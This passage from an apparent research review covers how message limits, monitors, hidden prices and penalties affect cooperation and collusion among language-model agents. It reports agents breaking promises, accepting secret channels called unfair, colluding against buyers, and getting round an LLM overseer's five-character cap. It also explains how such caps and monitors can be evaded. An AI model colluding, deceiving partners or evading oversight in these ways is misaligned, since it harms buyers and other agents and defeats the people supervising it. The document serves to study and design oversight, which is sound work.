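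In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of coding teams, the number of messages at first grew with the square of team size, mainly because more pairs of agents made contact for the first time. Beyond eight agents, messages to a single colleague fell from 34.6 to 12.2 per run, while broadcasts to the whole team rose from 12.3 to 34.0. The total barely changed, from about 47 to 46. Far more copies were reaching other agents, but a cap on messages sent would not have registered the increase unless it counted every delivered copy.

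Large teams need short messages even if nobody is worried about collusion. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) points out that an agent able to read W tokens at once can take in at most W/m messages of m tokens each. If a leader can read 200,000 tokens at once and has 1,000 helpers, their messages can average at most 200 tokens. The practical limit would be lower because the leader also needs space for its own instructions and work.

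### Agents that learn to work within a limit

Language-model agents usually meet a cap for the first time when an overseer imposes it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which improve through trial and error, can learn to communicate under a cap from the start. Their messages are often short lists of numbers. Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, define a bandwidth budget β for such agents by requiring

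σ × k × d ≤ β,

where σ is the fraction of the team that receives each message, k is the number of rounds per time step and d is how many numbers a message contains. An agent that sends 32 numbers to half the team in two rounds uses the same budget as one that sends 32 numbers to everyone once.

SLIM's designers lowered the bandwidth limit, β, in stages from 64 to 1 on tasks such as guiding cars across a junction when the drivers can't see one another. Several older designs performed much worse as the limit tightened, but SLIM lost little even under tight limits. The older designs used one internal representation both for messages and for choosing actions, so a smaller message also left the agent with less information for its own decisions. SLIM separates messaging from choosing actions. Some of the performance loss that researchers have attributed to low bandwidth may therefore come from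 the agents' design.

Canesse and colleagues trained new agents for every value of β, so their results probably show how well a team can adapt to a limit rather than what happens when an overseer suddenly limits an existing team's communication. They also set the budget in numbers instead of bits. A number in the common 32-bit format can take more than four billion values, so even β = 1 could leave ample capacity for collusion.

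Other work finds that agents need a minimum amount of communication. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), smaller messages largely preserved performance, but heavy compression slowed learning in a harder scenario. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) varied the number of communication rounds from one to eight for agents navigating a warehouse. The agents needed at least two rounds to solve any problems and did best with four, the number used in training. Further rounds tended to reduce collisions but did not raise the success rate.

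Training can help language-model teams use the same bandwidth better. Park and colleagues trained coordinators and members together on contract problems, rewarding only the final decision. The average score on a separate set of contracts rose from 12.0% to 22.4%, although the coordinator's questions became slightly shorter. The coordinator learned to question every member. It also did this on merger agreements, but the score there barely changed, from 5.1% to 5.6%. An overseer might be able to tighten a bandwidth cap after such training, but would have to test the team again on each new kind of work.

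### Exchanging internal vectors instead of words

At the other extreme, some researchers try to remove the bottleneck of language by having agents exchange their internal (hidden) states directly. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), a small trained network adapts the sender's states, and the receiving model processes them as if they were words in its input. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained network with a rotation that can be calculated directly. This method had the best or joint best score on 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

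A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has a raw capacity of 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 bits for a text token. Counting "tokens" can therefore be misleading. In *Be My Eye*, each of the robots' learned tokens consists of 1,152 four-byte numbers, so 32 tokens amount to about 1.2 million bits per step in each direction. Even the smallest budget tested, four tokens, allows about 147,000 bits.

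When agents pass on their internal states, the receiver may use very little of the information in them. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) tested this by replacing the sender's message with one about a different problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small Qwen model gained 15.0 percentage points from receiving messages and kept 8.3 of those points when the message was about the wrong problem. A larger Qwen model gained 10.0 points and kept 8.1. More than half of each gain therefore did not depend on what the sender had worked out about the problem. The samples had only 60 and 40 problems, so the exact split is uncertain.

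*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) likewise warns that, for models that refine a whole text in steps, better answers alone don't show that a message conveyed anything specific. Zhang and Emu also cite experiments in which compressed internal messages worked as well as full ones, or better. Both findings suggest that an overseer could cut the capacity of such channels substantially before the agents' work got worse.

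People can't read these vectors directly. Liu reports that developers are therefore settling on a mixture of vectors and text, with text wherever people have to oversee the result. *HyLaT* (2026) describes one such hybrid. Plots of its vectors form clusters by subject area, so an overseer could perhaps tell which subject two agents were discussing, but not whether they were dividing up a task or agreeing to overlook each other's mistakes. Unless the gains from vectors prove much larger than those Zhang and Emu measured, a team that needs supervision is probably better off using text.

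## Experiments on games with mixed motives

Two agents that work for different owners usually have goals that only partly match. Each gains if both cooperate, but may gain more by defecting while the other cooperates. Economists study such mixed motives with small games, and researchers have run tens of thousands of these games between language models, with and without messages. Cooperation in a game can represent either useful teamwork or collusion, so the games help to show how much agents need to communicate for each.

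### Four games and their payoffs

In each game, two players each choose A (the cooperative action) or B without seeing the other's choice. Lorè and colleagues used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 in all four games and changed only which outcome earns which payoff.

| Game | Both choose A | One chooses A, the other B | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 each | A earns 0, B earns 5 | 1 each |
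| Snowdrift | 3 each | A earns 1, B earns 5 | 0 each |
| Stag Hunt | 5 each | A earns 0, B earns 3 | 1 each |
| Harmony | 5 each | A earns 3, B earns 1 | 0 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more by choosing B whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both choose B than if they both choose A. In Snowdrift, each player does best by choosing the opposite of the other, like two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift who would each prefer the other to dig. The Stag Hunt is the matching game described earlier. In Harmony, A is always the better choice.

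Cheap talk changes none of these payoffs. In a single round, rational players would therefore ignore it in the Prisoner's Dilemma and wouldn't need it in Harmony. It is more likely to help in the Stag Hunt and Snowdrift, where the best action depends on what the other player is about to do. Repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma, because players can respond to B by playing B in later rounds.

### One word

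Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, tested one-word messages in a four-player Stag Hunt. A player who hunts the stag earns 10 if all the others do too and nothing otherwise, while a player who hunts a hare always earns 3. Among four different models, the cooperation rate was 0% without messages and 96.7% when each could first broadcast a single word. In groups made up of two pairs, each from one model family, the rate rose from 52.2% to 100%. Related models apparently share enough default behavior to need less communication.

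The word "stag" made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Vaguer words such as "together" worked less well because they didn't name an action. A word chosen freely from 10,000 common ones could carry about 13 bits, but these players needed only one bit to indicate stag or hare.

The payoffs and the instructions probably both helped. A player who plans to hunt a hare earns 3 regardless, so it gains nothing by falsely announcing "stag". In the two-player version above, it would gain 2 by deceiving its partner. The instructions also told players to send a word that would help them coordinate with the others. Players without the channel received no such hint, so the hint rather than the word may explain some of the effect.

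El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, followed this up with six model families and 720 games, most of them five rounds long. When all four players were honest, they all hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. The researchers then made one player announce "stag" every time but hunt a hare, which under the game's rules made a successful stag hunt impossible. The other players chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and still 38% in the fifth. Qwen and Llama models mostly kept trusting the announcement and earned 0.45 points a round, while Mixtral and DeepSeek models mostly stopped hunting the stag permanently and earned 2.42.

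El Mir and colleagues also limited whose words each player could see, a restriction that an overseer could impose. In a ring, each player saw the words of two neighbours. In a star, one central player saw everyone's words, and the others saw only the central player's word.

| Who sees the messages | Group cooperation when players know the rule | Group cooperation when they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70% | 100% |
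| Two neighbours | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central player sees all | 0% | 80% |

The limit itself reduced cooperation only slightly, but knowing about it reduced cooperation much more. El Mir and colleagues suspect that players who know they can't see some messages start to worry about what the unseen players intend. That can't be the whole explanation, because cooperation was also 30 points lower when players knew that everyone could see every message. The prompts for the uninformed players also left out the number of players, which may have made the game look simpler. Even so, an overseer who restricts who can receive messages should expect announcing the restriction to affect how agents behave. The announcement might be an easy way to discourage collusion, but in this experiment it discouraged honest agents from cooperating.

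Communication can also raise cooperation while lowering average earnings. Madmoun and Lahlou ran a ten-round game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, after which players can pay one token to punish another player by taking away three. With cheap talk (non-binding messages), contributions rose from 48% to 71%, but average earnings fell from 184 tokens to 128. A player who kept every token and escaped punishment would have had at least 200. Players who had signalled good intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment. When the pot was multiplied by four instead, cheap talk raised both contributions and earnings.

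### One sentence

Lorè and colleagues let players exchange one sentence before each round. They ran 19,200 ten-round pairings of four small open models, presenting each game in six ways, for example as a business or an environmental decision. On average, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages raised the share of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds in which both players cooperated from 42% to 72%, and joint cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game.

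The increase was nearly as large in Harmony as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although Harmony gives the players nothing to negotiate. That suggests the sentence was correcting a fault in the players more than settling a conflict between them. Granite, like Qwen, tended to alternate between A and B. Without messages, both models switched more than 90% of the time, whereas an agent that picked A at random with any fixed probability would switch at most half the time. Messages cut their switching by 83 and 74 percentage points. For Gemma and Falcon, which mostly didn't alternate, the reductions were 15 and 8 points. Those two already chose A in 86% to 93% of rounds in the Stag Hunt and Harmony, and messages changed those rates by less than 1.5 points.

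Messages clearly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and presentation, and clearly increased it in five. In all five, the model was Gemma or Falcon and the game was presented as a social or team situation.

To test whether the content of the sentence mattered, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded decisions and changed only the latest message. One replacement was a string of irrelevant facts, such as that the sky is blue. They calculated how likely the model was to switch actions. The table gives the reduction in that probability, in percentage points, compared with showing no message, so a negative number means the model was more likely to switch.

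| What the model read before acting | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its own message, presented as its partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Irrelevant facts, labelled as unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant facts, presented as its partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Falcon, irrelevant text worked as well as a real message, and for Qwen it had more than half the effect. Content did matter when the text was presented as the partner's: real messages beat irrelevant ones by 5 to 21 points in all four models. But Qwen's own words, presented as its partner's, steadied it as well as the real message did, though they contained nothing new about the partner's plans. The effect on Qwen seems to have depended more on receiving a plausible statement of intent than on information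 from the partner, and a cap on bits does not prevent an effect that doesn't depend on information.

The replays changed one message at a time and kept the earlier history, so they can't explain Granite's large improvement over whole games, which probably built up over several rounds.

### Ten numbers

An overseer can read agents' messages if they are written in text. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents can send only numbers. They ran 26,880 games between copies of GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 or DeepSeek-V3, using the same four kinds of game with somewhat different payoffs. The prompt made each agent either cooperative or selfish. Depending on the condition, agents sent nothing, wrote free text, or sent ten numbers of up to three digits with no agreed meaning. In one control condition, the models wrote random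 numbers for no stated purpose. In another, a computer supplied random numbers in place of their messages. Some runs used hexadecimal instead of decimal numbers.

A number of up to three digits can take 1,000 values, so a message of ten numbers can carry at most about 100 bits. The agents used far less. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o used only 39 different numbers, and the entropy was about 2.1 bits per number sent. A message therefore carried at most about 21 bits, and probably much less, since agents often sent the same number ten times.

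The agents favoured numbers taken from the payoffs. In Snowdrift, where mutual cooperation earned 3 and exploiting a cooperator earned 5, the most common exchange was a row of 3s from the cooperative agent and a row of 5s from the selfish one. A person who knows the payoffs can recognise this pattern afterwards but can't use it to predict what the agents will do. In the Stag Hunt, the most common exchange occurred in 18 of 50 games, and the cooperative agent cooperated in nine of those 18. Some replies were more elaborate. For example, one selfish agent received the start of the Fibonacci sequence, continued it correctly, and then chose the uncooperative action.

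Receivers seemed to respond to the numbers. Buscemi and colleagues tested whether an agent's action depended on the most frequent number in the message it received. In one-round games, they found a significant link in 21 of 60 testable combinations of model, game and personalities when agents were trying to communicate. They found a link in none of the 53 combinations when a computer supplied the numbers, but in 23 of 57 when the models wrote numbers that were supposed to be random. Like the irrelevant facts that steadied Falcon, a message could affect the receiver even if the sender wasn't trying to communicate anything.

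The test may also overstate how much the agents' messages influenced each other's actions. The second agent wrote its message after reading the first agent's, and both saw the full exchange before acting. The first agent's action could therefore match the reply it received because the action and the reply both followed from the first agent's earlier message.

Compared with free text, the other conditions increased cooperation in some cases and reduced it in others. The table gives some of the largest differences. A mixed pair has one cooperative and one selfish agent.

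| Model and game | Pair | Cooperation with free text | Cooperation in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | Both selfish | 14% | 0% with no messages |
| GPT-4o, Prisoner's Dilemma, last of ten rounds | Mixed | 53% | 19% with numbers of any kind |
| GPT-4o, Stag Hunt, one round | Mixed | 35% | 52% with no messages |
| DeepSeek-V3, Stag Hunt, one round | Mixed | 37% | 88% in all other conditions |
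| DeepSeek-V3, Prisoner's Dilemma, last of ten rounds | Both selfish | 18% | 96% with numbers of any kind |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Prisoner's Dilemma, one round | Both selfish | 2% | 53% with deliberate number messages |

Free text may have lowered cooperation because the prompt told agents to stay in character and be convincing. Selfish agents could argue for selfishness in free text, but not in a message of ten numbers. For example, one selfish agent told its partner that the ideal was for both to choose the uncooperative option.

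Pairs of cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when a computer supplied the numbers at random, compared with 95% in the other conditions. An overseer who scrambled messages to prevent collusion might therefore also disrupt honest cooperation.

Buscemi and colleagues conclude that monitors should look for statistical patterns in the messages, since these appeared in all four models, rather than for changes in behaviour, which differed between models. Their results also show that narrowing the channel by confining agents to numbers makes the messages much harder to read and has an unpredictable effect on behaviour. A fixed format keeps messages readable only if the overseer assigns each symbol a meaning and can check that the agents stick to it.

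### Paragraphs and conversations

Longer messages have not reliably worked better. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick send messages averaging roughly 200 to 720 characters in English, Arabic or Vietnamese. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, talking generally made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages. It made Llama more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. In the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one, GPT-4o learned to coordinate better over ten rounds when it couldn't talk.

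The channel that allowed the most communication was live chat between a person and a model. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against GPT-5.2. After every round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they couldn't chat with the model and in 84% when they could chat for three minutes before the first round. Chatting for two minutes before every round raised this to only 85%.

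One conversation was probably enough because the model was predictable. Even without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of games, while only 50% to 65% of people did. The conversation persuaded people to trust a partner that was going to cooperate anyway. After that they had little to discuss, because the model rarely broke an agreement first. Anwar and Georgalos contrast this with an earlier experiment between people in which talking every round raised cooperation further. Players in that experiment sometimes saw each other's moves incorrectly, which probably gave them more misunderstandings to clear up.

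People didn't need long messages to cooperate either. When two people chatted before every round, their typical message was two words long, and both cooperated in 69% of rounds. The experiment didn't include human pairs without chat, so we don't know how much the messages contributed. Two AI agents might need more or less communication than people do to trust each other.

### Whether a few bits are enough

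In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) directly measured how much information a message conveyed. Two copies of Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, played a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which each chosen action had a 10% chance of flipping by accident. After each round, they could send one sentence. For ordinary and benevolent agents, that sentence carried about 0.5 bits of information about the sender's next action beyond what the latest moves revealed, compared with 0.02 bits for agents told to deceive.

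In the earlier coin-matching example, half a bit was enough to match about 89% of the tosses. When ordinary agents had fallen into choosing B together, their chance of returning to cooperation was 9% without messages and 22% with them. Accidents keep happening in this game, so agents have a reason to keep sending messages, unlike the people who played against GPT-5.2.

A few bits seem to be enough for agents to start cooperating when each expects to gain from it, and half a bit per round helps them recover from mistakes. This makes it less likely that any capacity limit would allow useful cooperation while preventing collusion. The payoffs of a cartel can have the same form as those of a Prisoner's Dilemma, and even the tightest token cap allows a one-word message. Limits on who hears whom, or on how often agents can talk again after something goes wrong, look more promising than limits on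 message length.

The direction of this conclusion is much better supported than the numbers. None of these experiments tested messages of a word, a sentence and a paragraph with the same models in the same game, so every comparison of message lengths also compares different games and prompts. By the standards of late 2026, most of the models were small, like those of Lorè and colleagues, or old, like GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Stronger models are unlikely to alternate mechanically between two actions, so they may benefit less from a sentence that makes their play more consistent. They may also need fewer words to agree, or use their messages in more harmful ways.

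Short messages can also help deceptive agents exploit others. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this gained them little, because their partners stopped cooperating. They then tried a four-player game in which agents either harvest apples for themselves or clean up pollution that would otherwise stop the apples growing. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round without messages and 7.13 with messages of one sentence a round, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. Deceptive agents promised to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The benevolent agents kept cleaning because they couldn't stop without hurting one another.

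## Experiments on collusion with and without a message channel

In small games, a word or a sentence is often enough for agents to start cooperating. Researchers have tested how far this also holds for collusion by opening, restricting and closing message channels, first between people and more recently between language-model agents. Opening a channel usually increases collusion, but closing one is a less reliable way to reduce it, because sellers who can see one another's prices may not need messages to collude.

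### People in laboratory markets

In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), groups of two, four, six or eight students played firms that sold the same product and had no production costs. In each period, every firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and the firm with the lowest price served all 300 customers. Most groups first played without communicating, then played a second phase in which they could chat for a minute before setting prices.

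Chat raised profits in groups of every size, which standard theory doesn't predict. Suppose n firms share the market at a high price, and the game continues to another period with probability δ. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, and then a price war wipes out everyone's profits. Undercutting doesn't pay if δ is at least (n − 1)/n, whether or not the firms can talk. In the experiment δ was 5/6 from the 21st period on, so the condition held for two, four and six firms but not for eight.

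The gain from chatting was largest in medium-sized groups. Small groups colluded more easily with or without chat, so pairs probably had less to gain from talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) similarly argue in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* that real firms have less reason to form a cartel when they already earn high profits through tacit coordination. A ban on messages may therefore reduce collusion least in the markets where collusion is easiest.

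Firms also kept colluding after the experimenters closed the channel. This is a problem for the proposal by Idowu and colleagues to disable agents' channels once an overseer has detected collusion, since by then the agents may have agreed on enough to keep colluding without them.

Restricting what firms could say limited collusion more effectively. Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) compared free chat with non-binding price announcements in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*. With announcements alone, firms coordinated on a high price only when there were two of them with identical costs. Two firms with different costs charged more than they did without communication but showed little sign of coordinating, and larger groups rarely colluded. Free chat led to high prices in every kind of market.

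The announcements failed even though they carried enough bits. No buyer would pay more than 150, and naming a whole-number price up to that level takes about 7.2 bits, which cheap-talk theory suggests is plenty for choosing a plan. But Fonseca and Normann found that firms also used chat to settle conflicts, and a price alone can't clear up a misunderstanding or reassure a suspicious partner. In earlier experiments that Harrington and colleagues review, including one by Cooper and Kühn, announcements tended to raise prices at first, but prices then fell back most or all of the way, while the effect of chat lasted. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) found that "hard" information raised prices only slightly, while "soft" information raised them substantially.

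Harrington and colleagues report that making communication costly tends to raise prices. Firms may find a message more believable if the sender had to pay for it. An overseer who charges for messages in order to ration them could therefore make collusion worse.

### Language-model sellers in an auction

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable test with AI agents. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, which made $90 the competitive price. In each round, software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the price of each trade halfway between the two. In some sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The instructions did not suggest using these messages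 to collude.

Sellers with a message channel asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike as the session went on. Sellers without one stopped asking for more than the competitive price after about ten rounds. Yet the sellers who could send messages earned less in total. The table shows these two conditions and three others, in which sellers could send messages but also faced an overseer, pressure from their chief executive, or both. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated as total profit divided by average profit per trade.

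| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades, out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who held out for high prices apparently missed many sales. By the same estimate, opening the channel cut the buyers' combined gains from about $980 to about $410. Collusion can therefore greatly harm buyers without enriching the colluders, and an overseer who looks only for unusually high profits would miss it. The drop in the sellers' profits is less certain, because there were only ten sessions per condition and the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Sellers who could message each other were also profiting more from their high asking prices towards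 the end, so a longer session might have favoured them.

The overseer in this experiment was another language model, which read the sellers' messages and scored them for collusion from 1 to 4. After any score of 4, no seller could send more than five characters per message for the rest of the session. Trade prices were lower with the overseer, and asking prices varied more. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this limit may have left sellers too little bandwidth to coordinate fully on prices.

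However, a price such as 92.50 fits into five characters, so colluding sellers could still share the most useful information under the limit. Sellers kept trying to collude, for instance by sending a single down arrow. The instructions had also warned them from the start that they would lose their trading licences if they colluded, and they received a second warning when the limit took effect. The lower prices could be due to the warnings, the limit or both.

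Pressure for profit outweighed all of these effects. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that didn't maintain healthy margins, trades averaged about $96 with or without the overseer. Some of these sellers may have independently refused to lower their prices.

None of the experiments described here measures collusion at several message lengths while holding everything else constant, though the one with the five-character limit comes closest. A proper test would give the same sellers the same warnings, limit their messages to, say, 5, 50 or 500 characters, and measure the buyers' losses at each limit.

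### Whether agents accept a private channel

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would refuse a channel intended for collusion. They offered agents in a four-player game a private channel to one other player, and described it as secret and unfair to the others. Agents could refuse without penalty, and the channel opened only if the chosen partner also agreed.

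Ten of the twelve models accepted the private channel every time, even when the offer called it unfair. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer still described private, exclusive access but no longer called it unfair, Claude accepted every time and Qwen 58% of the time. Under the same neutral wording, these two models accepted harmless tools in at most 37% of cases, so they weren't just accepting whatever they were offered. Acceptance by newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also depended on the wording. Explicitly mentioning ethical concerns cut acceptance of the channel to 3% or less among the eight larger models.

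Because both agents had to agree to open the channel, one refusal kept it closed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but only 30% of the channels it proposed opened, mostly because it tended to pick Claude as its partner. A team of different models might get some protection this way, but the protection would be fragile, since anyone who wants agents to collude can leave out the word "unfair". It is better for an overseer to block unapproved channels at the gateway than to rely on agents to refuse them.

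Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models use the channel in two games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are, and only the next player may challenge them. Once the channel opened, the colluding players' challenge rate fell from 98% to 31%, and their scores rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. They bluffed only slightly more often, so the gain came mainly from partners not challenging each other's bluffs.

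The colluding players exchanged 1,869 messages over 31 games. About 80% revealed the sender's cards, 74% contained a promise not to challenge the partner, and 74% picked a target among the other players. A tight cap on total bits would have stopped most of the card reports, which players had to repeat as their hands changed. The partners could still have agreed not to challenge each other.

In another condition, two players received the same secret advice instead of a channel, which suggests how much a pact can achieve by itself. In Liar's Bar, the advice was to challenge others and never each other. Zeng and Rudzicz measured how evenly the players' total scores were spread, with 1 meaning equal scores. The figure in Liar's Bar was 0.74 with no secret tool, 0.69 with shared advice and 0.60 with a channel, so the advice produced about a third of the channel's effect without any messages between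 the partners. In Cleanup, a version of the apple-harvesting game, the advice produced more than half of the channel's effect (0.94, 0.79 and 0.67), even though it arrived five games later than the channel did. Copies of one model may share defaults without communicating, so they could start out with a pact of this kind.

### Plans that agents don't carry out

Agents' messages do not reliably show how much harm the agents do. *Colosseum* gave teams of agents cooperative tasks, such as arranging patient transfers between hospitals or dividing up software work. All the agents could use a public channel, and in some runs two of them also had a secret one. To measure collusion, the experimenters had a language model score the messages from 0 to 5. They also compared how far the pair and the other agents each fell short of the best result they could have achieved by changing only their own choices.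 The pair had an advantage if it fell short by less.

When the pair received no instruction to collude, the secret channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models. This is weak evidence that the channel had an effect, because chance alone would produce 11 or more increases about a third of the time. The collusion score of the messages rose by at least one point in only two models. When the experimenters told the pair to maximise its joint reward, both counts rose to 15. Chance alone would produce 15 or more increases only about 1% of the time.

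Although the two totals match, the models whose messages looked most collusive were not the ones whose pairs gained the most. Across the 19 models, the two measures had a weak negative correlation (−0.14 with the instruction and −0.24 without it). *Colosseum* calls it "collusion on paper" when agents plan in their messages to collude but often don't act on the plan. They may coordinate badly or lack the actions they need. Other pairs gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent.

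In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reliably achieved their aims, but coalitions of ordinary departments often couldn't, however much they planned. In the software task, colluding agents that claimed authority over their colleagues or traded favours with them sometimes all ended up on the same attractive task, and their own shortfall rose to as much as 2.8 times its level without persuasion.

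An overseer who judges a bandwidth limit by how collusive the remaining messages look could be badly misled. The models with higher collusion scores tended to be wordier, so shorter messages might lower the score while the pair gained just as much from colluding. Measuring outcomes avoids this problem. *Colosseum* also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra capacity, because the pair with a secret channel could say more. Giving every agent the same total message budget, with or without a secret channel, would help separate the two effects.

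### Prices as a channel

Sellers can reach high prices without exchanging messages. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, had two copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for competing products over 300 periods. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from the previous period. Garra scored the prices on an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge. At the competitive price, neither seller could gain by changing its price in a single period.

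Both versions of the prompt asked for the highest long-run profit without mentioning coordination, and they differed by only one sentence. When that sentence told the agent not to take actions that undermine profitability, prices averaged 0.57 on the index, above the competitive level. When it said instead that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more, prices averaged −0.17, slightly below the competitive level.

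Garra's design follows earlier work by Fish and others, in which GPT-4 agents charged more than the competitive price under both prompts. When Fish and others rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text that expressed worry about a price war, the agent's next price was significantly higher. If agents' notes help keep prices up, an overseer who detects collusion may want to erase the notes as well as close the channel. Regulators cannot do this with people, whose memories may have kept collusion going in Fonseca and Normann's markets.

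A posted price is a channel, since a rival can see it and respond. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language-model agent competed with a seller that followed a fixed rule, raising its price by one step after making a sale and lowering it by one step after making none. Their products were identical, so customers bought from the cheaper seller and split evenly if the prices were equal. From the third period on, the agent matched the other seller's price. Each tie gave the rule-following seller a sale, so it raised its price, and the agent matched the increase. By period 21 both were charging the highest price allowed, and they stayed there.

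No cap on messages could have prevented this. If sellers choose among 21 prices, each posted price can carry up to 4.4 bits. In the double auction, an asking price in whole cents between $80 and $100 could carry almost 11 bits, and rounding to whole dollars would cut that to 4.4. Agrawal and colleagues count tiny price changes in a quiet market as possible signals of a wish to cooperate. Rounding might make such signalling harder, but sellers could still match one another's prices.

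Hiding rivals' prices reduces collusion more. Bichler and colleagues started from a market in which two language-model agents charged close to the monopoly price, then changed its features one at a time or together, with five runs for each change. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price index, as did replacing the period-by-period record with a summary. Doing both lowered it further, and it fell to 0.13 when the agents also chose a range of prices every 50 periods instead of one price each period. Showing the agents a shorter record did not lower prices. Prices depended on whether agents could follow their rival's moves, which a limit on the amount of information would not have addressed. With full records and visible prices, 96% to 99% of the agents' written explanations discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when the experimenters hid the prices and summarised the record.

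A seller can still learn something about a hidden price from its own sales. If customers all go to the cheaper seller, each seller gets all of the sales, half of them or none, so its sales convey at most 1.58 bits per period about the rival's price. In a market of this kind, Bichler and colleagues paired two differently designed agents and hid the rival's price from one of them. That agent kept making sales at high prices, so it raised its price. The market price averaged 0.26 near the end, compared with 0.36 when both agents could see prices and no more than about 0.13 under competition. These were single runs, so the exact prices mean little, but the runs show that hiding prices doesn't always restore competition.

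Hiding prices makes sellers more dependent on messages, but this too is easier in some markets than in others. Idowu and colleagues note that antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids over open auctions, because a cartel member can then undercut its partners without them noticing immediately. A platform that runs auctions between AI agents could also use sealed bids. An online shop can't easily hide its prices from competitors because its customers have to see them.

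### Making collusion unprofitable

Overseers can also leave communication channels unrestricted and punish the results of collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Cournot markets, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms run by language models could each make two products. In earlier work on this kind of market, such firms had divided the market without exchanging messages, each specialising in one product and facing little competition.

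The remedy was a published set of rules that a program enforced. After each round, the program checked quantities, prices and market shares for signs that the firms were dividing the market. A firm that showed such signs received a warning, then fines, and finally a suspension. It could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. Each firm received a notice of its status every round. The rules never altered a firm's decisions directly.

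For this to deter a firm that cares only about profit, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the gain from colluding. If p is the chance that evidence triggers a penalty, S the cost of that penalty and Δπ the extra profit from collusion, the condition is pS ≥ Δπ. For example, if dividing the market brings in an extra $100 and the program penalizes it a quarter of the time, the penalty must cost the firm at least $400. The condition doesn't depend on how the firms coordinate, so it applies whether they use open messages, hidden ones or none at all.

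Across 90 runs per condition, the rules reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. The average collusion score fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), so moderate collusion remained common. Writing a ban on collusion into the firms' prompts did not reliably reduce collusion.

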